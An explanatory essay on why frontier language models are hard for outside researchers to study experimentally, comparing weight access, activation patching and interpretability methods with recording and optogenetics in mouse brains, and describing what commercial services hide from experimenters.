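# Why frontier language models are hard to study experimentally compared with animal brains and human subjects

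## What an experiment on a language model involves

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do this with an artificial neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that use numbers set by training on enormous amounts of text. Frontier models are the most capable large language models at a given time. Researchers outside the companies that build these models now experiment on them much as other researchers experiment on people and animals. They give the model a question or a situation, change something, and see whether the reply changes.

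A language model should in one respect be easier to study than a brain, because its owner can record every intermediate value in the network, alter any part of it and make exact copies. Nobody can do all of that with a brain. But the owner is usually a company that keeps the network on its own computers, and most other researchers can only send the model text and read its replies. How much they can learn this way depends on what happens between the text they send and the reply they receive.

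### From text to probabilities

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns the tokens into numbers and passes these through the layers of the network. The network's architecture is the arrangement of its operations, and its weights are the numbers it learned in training. Together they determine how the model turns input into output. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion weights, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input. The weights roughly correspond to the strengths of the connections between neurons in a brain, and the activations to the neurons' momentary firing.

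Training sets the weights in three stages, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. During pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gives more probability to the word that came next in a text. Instruction tuning does the same with requests paired with good responses. Preference alignment then adjusts the weights to favour whichever of two responses a judge, usually a person, liked better. A user's prompt changes the activations but not the weights. A hostile conversation therefore does not change the network that answers later ones, though the company's service may store notes about the user.

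At the end of the chain the network produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities. If $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is an adjustable setting, the temperature, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary holds only *mat*, *sofa* and *roof*, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls towards 0, and the three probabilities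 are nearly equal at a very high temperature.

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. It could instead always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), which in theory gives the same text on every run. Jurafsky and Martin note that such text tends to be generic and repetitive, so random sampling is the usual practice.

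Temperature can mislead an experimenter who does not know its value. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 1 yield exactly the same probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 0.5. An experimenter who finds *mat* in 870 of a thousand replies cannot tell whether the network scored *mat* far above the rest or the service used a lower temperature. Counting replies is also slow. Some services return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, so one query gives what hundreds of sampled replies can only estimate. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1, the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, spaced exactly as the scores are.

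### What a controlled experiment needs

A researcher might ask a small question, such as whether a model gives different advice about a drug dose to a user who claims to be a nurse. A controlled experiment to answer it has four requirements, all familiar from work on mice.

An experimenter has to know which weights a model is running, its sampling temperature and what instructions it has been given, just as they would need to know a mouse's strain, sex, age and history. Companies usually place instructions called a system prompt before the user's message. These can be long, and Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words.

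An experiment should vary one factor and hold everything else constant. The two prompts should differ only in the claim to be a nurse, for the same reason that a control mouse gets an injection of salt water rather than none.

The measurement has to be precise enough to detect the effect. If the claim lowers the probability of a particular dose from 0.90 to 0.80, sampling ten replies under each condition will probably not reveal the change, but reading the probabilities directly will.

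Finally, outside researchers must be able to repeat the whole experiment. To do that, they need a clear published description and access to the same model.

Closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot obtain, meet these requirements poorly. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems that correspond to them fairly closely. The versioning problem is that the company may change or retire the model behind a name, which undermines both knowledge of the subject and repetition. The credit assignment problem weakens control, because hidden parts of the service, such as filters or web search, may have shaped the reply, and outsiders cannot attribute a change to the language model itself. The information restriction problem limits measurement, because text alone leaves out the probabilities and the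 activations.

### Measuring, comparing and explaining

How much these problems matter depends on the researcher's aim. Michaelov and colleagues separate three aims. Model evaluation measures what a model does with a given input, such as how many test questions it answers correctly. Model comparison puts two or more models through the same evaluation. It has all the weaknesses of that evaluation and one more, which is that a difference between two commercial services may come from the networks or from whatever the companies have added around them. Model interpretability tries to find which feature of the architecture, the training data or the activations produces a behaviour. Some interpretability work uses only prompts and replies, and some examines the network's internals. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens the first approach to behavioural psychology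 and the second to neuroscience.

Even a plain evaluation can require the probabilities a model assigns to words, as well as the text it produces. In one example from Michaelov and colleagues, Marissa has gone camping without her pillow and fills an old sweater with something as a substitute. *Leaves* would be an unusual word there but a physically possible one, unlike *water*. A researcher who wants to know whether the model's text is consistent with the physical world should check which of the two words gets the higher probability, because neither may ever appear in a sampled reply.

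They conclude that closed models suit evaluation and comparison "only in principle", and that mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's insides, cannot use them at all. They accept closed models for existence proofs. A single transcript of a system performing a task shows that it could, whatever later happens to that version, and anyone can check a mathematical proof without knowing where it came from. They also accept closed models when the product itself is the object of study, as in research on how chatbots affect their users.

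The verdict on evaluation is strict, perhaps too strict. A measurement of a commercial service on a particular date is still a measurement, and it may be exactly what a hospital wants when deciding whether to buy that service. The problem is generalizing from "this service gave these answers in March" to a claim about the model, which is the kind of claim scientists mostly want.

### Four ways to reach a model

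*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of model release, from fully closed to fully open. For someone planning an experiment, four routes of access cover most cases.

| Route | What the researcher can do | Examples in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Type messages and read replies; the company controls the rest | ChatGPT, Claude, the Gemini app |
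| API, an interface through which software sends requests | Automate thousands of queries, add instructions, adjust some settings, sometimes read log-probabilities | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 |
| Downloaded weights | Run the model on hardware of one's choice, read and alter weights and activations, keep a copy | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo |
| Work inside the company | Whatever the company permits, which may include weights, training data and unreleased models | The closed models above and their unreleased successors |

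Anyone who pays can use many of the leading language models. OpenAI offers its two newest models through ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex and the API, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Google's announcements, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), list developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers among those who get access.

A single model can be available through several access routes. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the model through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights later. The weights came out on 4 November, so for twelve days outsiders had to treat the model as closed, without access to the internals they can now examine. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model.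 Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is available to all users, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. An experimenter who found the two behaving differently might have learned only about the safeguards, not about the underlying network.

Downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each model's score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. As of 3 December 2026, this had happened 93 days earlier for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days earlier for Amazon Ergo, the leading American model with public weights. The real gap may be wider, because companies can have a model that reaches a given score before releasing it.

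People who write about auditing AI companies classify access by what the researcher can see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), black-box access means submitting inputs and analysing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company developed and deployed the system. A chat window therefore gives black-box access, and an API that returns log-probabilities gives limited grey-box access. Downloaded weights give white-box access, but the developer may still keep the training data secret. Black-box access also varies in degree. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes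 in it access to special versions that do not refuse requests.

The fourth route is narrow because outside assessors get only the access that the developer chooses to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that this is often limited to black-box use of the API. It also cites examples of deeper access. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, ran pilot projects with companies.

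### From research object to product

Leading language models were much easier to obtain a few years ago. Anyone could download BERT and T5, which Google researchers published around 2019. La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language-Models-as-a-Service* that BERT's Apache licence and the MIT licence of OpenAI's GPT-2 let people copy, modify and even sell the software. Early models were also small enough for a laboratory to train on a few graphics processors. Less than five years later, according to the same paper, the best models needed dedicated data centres and supercomputers.

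When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private but sold access to the language model itself, with no larger system around it. Customers could obtain the probabilities of tokens they chose, and Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that still offers this. Companies then moved to finished products, such as ChatGPT and its rivals, and published less about them as competition grew. Their motives are only partly commercial, since open access to a capable model also helps people who want to misuse it. La Malfa and colleagues observe that the most powerful and riskiest models have become the hardest to analyse.

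A language model's weights, architecture and input determine every activation and every probability, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Quanta Magazine compares the available data to a perfect map of a person's brain with a separate electrode on each neuron. Nobody has anything close to that for a mouse. But a biologist who orders laboratory mice learns their strain, sex and age from the supplier, decides what they eat, and may put electrodes into them. An outsider who experiments on Claude Fable 5 lacks comparable background information. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed for both Fable and Claude Mythos 5, which were released in June 2026.

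Secrecy explains much of the difficulty of studying frontier language models, but probably not all of it. Even researchers with access to every weight and activation struggle to predict how a model will respond to a new prompt. Quanta Magazine writes that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation."

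## What full access to a model allows, compared with recording from a brain

Anyone who has a language model's weights and enough hardware to run it can do experiments that no neuroscientist can do on a mouse. Chris Olah, who studies how neural networks work internally, listed the main advantages in his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Most of his examples come from networks that classify images, and some apply to language models better than others.

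### Recording every unit

A network's units, or artificial neurons, are numbers in a computer's memory, so software can save all of them for as many inputs as the researcher wants. Olah mentions that people in his field often have recordings of every neuron's response to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, and the neurons do not tire. A researcher who forgot to save something can run the same input again through the unchanged network.

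Electrodes in a living brain record far less, typically dozens to hundreds of single neurons, according to *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*. In one very large survey, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues pooled recordings from 139 mice in twelve laboratories. They inserted probes 699 times and detected 621,733 sources of electrical activity, some of which combined signals from several neurons. After strict quality checks they had 75,708 well-isolated neurons, about 108 per insertion. That total is about a thousandth of the roughly 70 million neurons in one mouse brain, and it is spread over 139 animals.

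The connections between neurons are even harder to record. In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for things like the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came fairly close for one mouse. They showed the animal films while a microscope recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons. Then they removed the tissue, which ruled out any further experiments on that mouse. They spent twelve days cutting the tissue into 27,972 slices and six months photographing the slices with electron microscopes. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions between neurons.

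As Olah argued, even a complete wiring diagram of a brain does not directly give the strength of each connection. He was a little too pessimistic in arguing that it would also leave out whether each connection excites or inhibits, since Bae and colleagues could sort their neurons into excitatory and inhibitory classes. In an artificial network, the weights give both the strength and the sign of every connection, and anyone who has the network has all the weights.

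Image networks have a further advantage because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so a researcher who understands one neuron also understands its thousands of copies. Olah puts the number of distinct neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, at about 1,000, which is few enough for a person to look at one by one. The corresponding first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million. Language models also reuse their weights at every position in a text, but this helps much less because the largest have far too many for anyone to inspect that way.

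### Finding out what drives a unit

Suppose a neuron in an image classifier becomes active whenever a photograph contains a dog's head. It might be responding to the whole head, to just an ear, or to a watermark common in dog photographs. To find out, a researcher can generate a picture that activates the neuron. Software starts with random noise, calculates how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change the neuron's activity, adjusts all the pixels to increase that activity, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final picture is there because it made the neuron more active. If a whole head appears, an ear alone was probably not enough. Olah calls this method feature visualization. It is harder to use with text, because a token cannot change slightly the way a pixel can.

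A neuroscientist has no formula for a living neuron and so cannot calculate these adjustments. An alternative is to train an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses and then study that network. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* takes this approach with neurons from the mouse that Bae and colleagues recorded. Olah doubts that such a substitute establishes causes equally well, because an optimised picture may contain things that excite the artificial network but that the real neuron does not need. Researchers can no longer check this by showing the picture to the mouse, because its brain has been sliced.

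### One subject in many laboratories

Different researchers can also study the same network. People in Olah's field know neuron 447 of layer 4c in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and he once recognised by eye the neurons a colleague elsewhere had used for a picture on Twitter. A neuroscientist who reads about an interesting neuron in someone else's mouse cannot examine it. Even the people who found it soon lose track of it, because probes cannot stay in the brain forever and neurons change.

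The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, has measured how far recording probes land from their intended site. *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten of the collaboration's laboratories made 121 recordings aimed at a single site in the mouse brain, using the same surgery, training, type of probe and data processing. Experimenters often had to move the probe to avoid a blood vessel, which shifted the entry point by 104 µm on average. When the team reconstructed the brains afterwards, they found that the probes had entered 356 µm from the planned point on average, and at an angle 7.5 degrees off. Some had missed the deeper targets altogether. Differences in brain size did not explain the error. The team suspects it arose because the skull landmarks that experimenters navigate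 by do not line up exactly with the tissue underneath.

Only 82 of the 121 recordings were fit for the main analysis. Hardware failures had cost ten, and too many noisy channels another ten.

Banga and colleagues counted a measurement as reproducible if it showed no systematic difference between laboratories. Firing rates, the number of usable neurons per electrode, the strength of local voltage rhythms and the noise level were all reproducible. The only basic electrical property that was not was the size of the voltage spikes in one visual area. Neurons' activity during the task was less reproducible. In the same visual area, laboratories differed in the proportion of neurons that responded when the pattern appeared. In parts of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, they differed on some tests of how much firing rates changed. In one part of the thalamus, one laboratory found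 an average change of zero as the mouse began to move, and another found a large and consistent change. The team looked for a simple explanation but found none. Analyses of a neuron's whole pattern of responses were more reproducible than individual tests.

These laboratories had standardised their methods far more than independent groups normally do, so results in the ordinary literature presumably vary more. Using copies of one network removes nearly all of these sources of variation. Two groups can still disagree about what neuron 447 does, but they can be sure they are studying the same neuron, whereas a recording from a brain can miss its target by a third of a millimetre.

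### Rewinding a conversation or a training run

Researchers can also return a model to an earlier state. In the experiment on whether a model treats a self-described nurse differently, suppose the model's fifteenth message gives a dose it had refused to give before. An experimenter who controls the model can restore the conversation as it stood at the fourteenth message, change one word, and let it continue. They can repeat this a thousand times with different changes, and no branch affects the others. Human volunteers remember the first attempt, so psychologists need a separate group of people for each version of an experiment and have to choose the versions in advance. With a language model, a researcher can notice an odd behaviour by chance and then work backwards to find its cause.

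Branching a conversation is so easy that a researcher can try a thousand changes, but some will seem to matter by chance. A cause isolated in one conversation may also not operate in another, so the researcher needs to check it in fresh conversations.

Developers can also return to earlier points in training by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made at intervals. Running the same test on each checkpoint shows roughly when a behaviour appeared. A developer can also restart from an early checkpoint and leave out certain examples to find out whether they were responsible. Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, taught the basic version of the wheel task to 140 mice in seven laboratories. Once trained, the mice behaved much the same in every laboratory. But the fastest had needed 3 days and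 the slowest 59, average training times differed between laboratories, and differences in the number of trials per session did not explain the variation. The researchers could not return the slowest mouse to its first day and change one thing to find out why it had taken so long.

### Swapping activations

The two fields differ most in the interventions they allow. Olah gives examples from several kinds of network. Bau and colleagues (2018) switched off neurons in an image generator and made trees or windows disappear from its pictures. Hilton and colleagues (2020) removed a game-playing program's ability to detect one particular enemy and left its other skills intact. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote a large piece of a network by hand and spliced it into the original.

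Switching things off is a blunt test, however. As a language model processes *The Eiffel Tower is in*, its activations reflect which landmark this is, but also that the text is in English and that the name of a place should follow. Setting some activations to zero may damage all of this at once. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter replaces activations with those from another input that differs in one chosen respect, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the procedure into three runs of the model:

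1. In the clean run, the model processes *The Eiffel Tower is in*, and the software saves its activations. The experimenter subtracts the logit of *Rome* from the logit of *Paris*. Suppose the difference is 4.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes *The Colosseum is in*. *Rome* now scores higher, and the difference is −2.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one component of the network the software overwrites the activations with the ones saved from the Eiffel Tower prompt. Everything after that point is computed as usual. The difference is now 2.5.

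At temperature 1, a difference of 4 makes *Paris* about 55 times as probable as *Rome*, a difference of −2 makes it about a seventh as probable, and a difference of 2.5 makes it about 12 times as probable. To express the effect of the patch on a common scale, the experimenter divides the change it produced by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

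A recovery of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the original preference. Patching this single component restored three quarters of it. The experimenter then repeats the patched run for every other component to map where the model distinguishes between the two landmarks. The map does not show where the model determines that the answer should be a city, because both prompts require one.

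The result of a swap depends on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes *Nobel Peace* with *Prize*. One component copies the information "Nobel" to the position of *Peace*, and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of *Prize*. In one experiment, researchers restore activations from *Nobel Peace* in a run on random words. Restoring the copying component does nothing, because the information about *Peace* is still missing, but restoring the later neuron is enough to produce *Prize*. In the opposite experiment, which puts activations from the random words into a run on *Nobel Peace*, damaging either component breaks the completion, so both are necessary. If the network had two components that could each produce the completion alone, restoring either would work, and damaging only one would do nothing.

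Researchers have found spare components in real networks that normally contribute little to a task but take over when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the spares compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 2 points to the score of the right answer would lower the score by only 0.6, and an experimenter who did not know about the spares would badly underestimate the component's contribution.

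The same confusion arises with brains. Temporarily silencing a motor or sensory area can severely impair an animal, while animals with permanent damage to the same area are unaffected or recover within days, according to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*. Another area may have taken over from the damaged one, or the silenced area may never have been directly involved, and silencing it merely disrupted an area downstream. The second explanation applied in one songbird experiment, where behaviour recovered once the downstream area had adjusted its activity.

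Optogenetics is the nearest thing to patching in a living brain. Researchers genetically modify neurons to produce proteins that respond to light, then use a laser to switch the neurons on or off. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, compared several ways of using it to silence small regions of cortex in awake mice. The best methods eliminated more than 80 per cent of the firing near the laser, at low power. But the silenced region covered about a millimetre, even though blue light fell to half its intensity within 135 µm to the side. Neurons beyond the light went quiet because they lost their normal input from neurons inside it. After the laser turned off, the region fired more than usual for a while, which limits how precisely an experimenter can time the intervention.

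Optogenetic silencing is coarse, given that the tissue Bae and colleagues reconstructed had more than 200,000 cells in about a cubic millimetre. A patch to a language model changes exactly the values the experimenter chose and has no after-effects on the next run. Its effects also spread, but only forward through the computation, and the experimenter can record all of them. A patch can also insert any value, while silencing imposes something close to zero. One advantage of optogenetics is that it can target a biological cell type wherever it occurs, whereas a language model's units have no such labels.

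Researchers can control an intervention perfectly and still be unsure how to interpret it. An earlier study by Meng and colleagues (2022) had located the recall of facts mainly in a network's early and middle layers, by corrupting the prompt with random noise added to the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda tried both this method and substituting another name, as in the Colosseum example, on the model GPT-2 XL. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with substituted names. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that don't occur in normal use, and they recommend substitution. Researchers have also still not settled what to patch. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a 2026 study of how models recover from damaged inputs, patches the damaged and intact positions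 separately at every layer.

### A complete record is not an explanation

Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether unlimited recording and intervention would be enough to understand a brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the Apple I computer's processor, which people already understand. The simulation gave them the state of each of the processor's 3,510 transistors at every moment, and they treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours.

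"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing each transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checking whether three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. Those transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that one game needed at that moment and another did not. A neuroscientist who saw only the results of the removals might wrongly conclude that one of the transistors was specific to Donkey Kong.

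Other methods misled Jonas and Kording in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. Averaged over regions, the chip's activity had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these revealed little about the computation. One statistical method correctly identified the clock signal and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Even together, the results did not show what electrical engineering students learn about the chip, that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next.

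Jonas and Kording accept the obvious objection that a brain is not a processor. They also admit that a video game is a poor probe because it uses many of the chip's functions at once. Removing transistors might have taught them more if they had made the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. Their experiment is good evidence against the idea that enough data will lead to understanding, but weaker evidence about what a patient experimenter could achieve with well-chosen tasks. The project would have been impossible without the chip's complete wiring diagram, which other people had used to build the simulation.

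Neuroscience has met the same limit. Researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that this was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. *Open Data In Neurophysiology* (Gillon, Baker and colleagues, 2025) warns that recording from more neurons may not automatically bring better insight.

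Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes using artificial networks to test which neuroscience methods work. They resemble brains more than a processor does, and they learn their task instead of following a design. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task. Lindsay counts this as a benefit, because people who know the right answer can convince themselves that their method led them to it. She would judge a method by whether its results suggest a new experiment and whether that experiment comes out as predicted. For example, if an analysis of a network that reads handwritten digits seems to separate activity about the digit from activity about smudges on the image, deleting the smudge-related activity should make the network read better.

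The Donkey Kong transistor shows that the prediction has to be demanding. Removing the transistor stops Donkey Kong every time. The idea that it is specific to that game fails only when someone uses it to predict something new, such as which transistors matter for a fourth game. Full access does not supply the explanation, but its greatest value may be that researchers can easily run such tests on an artificial network and discard wrong explanations in an afternoon.

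Looking at single neurons is often a poor way to find explanations. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which neurons with a clear preference for one kind of input mattered much less than neuroscientists would have expected. Strong preferences sometimes went with worse performance. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity and interpretability researchers call it polysemanticity, and He and colleagues list it among the problems the two fields share.

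The usual explanation for artificial networks is superposition. A network can represent more things than it has units if it represents each thing with a combination of units instead of a single unit. For example, a network with two units could represent three topics as pairs of activations: chemistry as (1, 0), baseball as (−0.5, 0.87) and French cooking as (−0.5, −0.87). These are three arrows at equal angles in a plane. A later layer can test for chemistry by measuring how far the current activations point along the chemistry arrow. The result is 1 for a text about chemistry and −0.5 for a text about either of the others, and the layer can treat negative results as zero. Two units can therefore represent three topics without confusion, as long as only one comes up at a time. A text about both chemistry and baseball would register each at half strength. An experimenter who recorded only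 the second unit would find that it rises for baseball and falls for French cooking, and might look for something the two have in common. Switching that unit off would disturb both topics. Researchers therefore often look for meaningful combinations of units instead of meaningful individual units, and the number of possible combinations is enormous.

### Who has these advantages

Almost everything on Olah's list requires the weights. He and his colleagues could compare findings about neuron 447 because they all had a copy of InceptionV1. For a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2, only Anthropic's staff and people Anthropic gives access to can record every activation, patch it or optimise an input against it. An outsider can run a version of the branching experiment by sending an edited conversation through the API, but can't be sure that the rest of the system has stayed the same. Downloaded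 weights are enough for recording and patching, but rewinding the training also requires the checkpoints and the training data.

Brain recordings are laborious to make, but neuroscientists increasingly share them. Meshulam et al. and Bae et al. have put their data online for anyone to use. The Allen Institute's OpenScope programme also makes new recordings for outside researchers whose proposals pass a double-blind review, according to Gillon et al. A student can therefore look up how tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse responded to a film, but cannot look up any activations in Claude Fable 5.2.

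## What outsiders can observe and control in a commercial model

An outsider can only send text to a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2, change a few settings and read the replies. Whether that is enough for an experiment depends on what the company's service does to the prompts and replies. In the drug-dose experiment, the researcher sends the nurse prompt and the control prompt a few hundred times each. A commercial service may put a system prompt and stored notes in front of each one, check it with a filter and choose a model to answer it. The service may then let that model reason and use tools, sample the reply and check it, so the network the researcher wants to study does only part of the work.

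### Before the network processes the prompt

In a chat product, the company writes the system prompt. Michaelov and colleagues believe that nearly all closed chat services use one that users cannot see, and that Claude is one of the few whose company publishes any part of it. If a hidden system prompt contains an instruction about health professionals, an experiment on that topic will measure how well the model follows the instruction, and the researcher will not know. Researchers who use an API write their own instructions.

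Even in an API, a model's name can refer to a network plus other software. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists "Healthcare" configurations of four models, released on 24 November 2026. Each combines the model with additional software for clinical questions, and any web search uses a special index of medical sources. A researcher who ran the nurse experiment on one of these configurations would be testing the whole system.

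Some chat products also adapt to what a user has written in earlier conversations. If a researcher sends the nurse prompts first and the control prompts second from the same account, the service may store the claim and apply it to both. Researchers can avoid this by using an API, because they supply the conversation history in the request. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one such API, describes the input as a list of the messages so far.

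Next, a filter may check the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5 came with safety classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, which check both the request and the reply as the model generates it. When a classifier declines a request, the API returns a refusal code and a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", so researchers can count these refusals separately from those the model itself generates. But the code doesn't show how close the classifier came to blocking the requests it let through. OpenAI offers a filter that researchers can add to their own requests and set to score text without blocking it. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra's work as an agent for signs of misalignment, and this monitoring can halt a conversation for review.

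The service may then choose which model answers. Sampaio (2025), in *The invisible orchestrator*, describes how ChatGPT began doing this with GPT-5, sending simple requests to a small, fast model and complex ones to a slower model, and also deciding whether to search the web. He worries that the same question could take different routes for reasons the user cannot see, such as server load, but he does not measure how often this happens. A consistent router could be worse for the nurse experiment than an erratic one, because if mentioning a profession makes a prompt look more complex, the nurse prompts will go to the slower model every time, and the researcher will mistake a difference between two models for an effect of the claim.

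API users name the model they want, which removes most of this problem, but some requests are still rerouted. Anthropic's customers can opt in to having another model answer requests that Fable's classifiers refuse. Since October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google, 2026).

### From the prompt to the reply

Most leading models now generate reasoning before they reply. This reasoning is ordinary text that becomes part of the network's input, so it affects the reply. In the nurse experiment, it would be useful to know whether the reasoning mentions the user's profession, even though it may not accurately describe how the network reached its answer.

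Outsiders could once read more of a model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, could show its reasoning step by step. When Anthropic released the Claude 4 models on 22 May 2025, its API began returning a summary along with an encrypted copy of the full text. Claude Fable 5 never returns the full text, and it returns a summary only if the user asks for one. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* describes a similar encrypted record, called a thought signature, which software passes back so that the model can continue its reasoning across requests. Companies show the raw reasoning to a few selected assessors, but everyone else has only a summary and cannot compare it with the original.

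Outsiders also can't always switch the reasoning off. Claude Opus 5.5 and the Fable models always reason, and the model determines how much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as models that always reason, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without it. Users can set a general level of effort, but two prompts at the same level may get different amounts of reasoning. Since 27 May 2026 Anthropic has reported how many reasoning tokens each reply used, so a researcher can at least check whether the nurse prompts get more.

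Hidden reasoning also complicates branching experiments, which are easy for someone who has the weights. With Claude Fable 5.2, a researcher can change the latest message in a conversation and let the model continue. But if they change an early message and send back the reasoning from later turns, the API returns an error. They have to leave that reasoning out, so they cannot vary one early sentence while holding everything after it constant.

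Tools are easier to control. An API user decides whether the model can search the web or run code, while a chat product may make that choice automatically. Michaelov and colleagues cite a system that did better at arithmetic than its language model alone because it could use a calculator. A correct sum from a chat product is therefore weak evidence that the network itself can do arithmetic.

Researchers can withhold a tool but cannot always force the model to use it. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* says that Claude Fable 5 accepted a setting that forced a particular tool call, but that Fable 5.1 rejects this setting. To study the effect of web search on Fable 5.1, a researcher has to offer the tool and ask the model to use it, knowing that it may not. Discarding the replies in which it did not search would make the comparison unfair, because those replies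 may come from the questions that looked easiest.

Then the software samples the tokens. Two settings, separate from temperature, restrict which ones it can draw. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches *p*. In the cat example, *mat*, *sofa* and *roof* had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With top-p at 0.9, the first two are enough, so *roof* can never appear, however many times the researcher samples. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99, which cuts off slightly more of the rare tokens.

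Claude's sampling now includes a watermark. Normally a random number decides between candidate words such as *overcast* and *grey*. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words now supply the randomness, so that anyone with the key can estimate whether Claude wrote a text. The watermark also covers API replies, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic found no effect on quality, and a test on Google's Gemini traffic found no significant difference in users' ratings. Neither result rules out a problem for experimenters. If the preceding words help determine each choice, a thousand replies to one prompt may not be independent draws, and an outsider without the key can't easily check.

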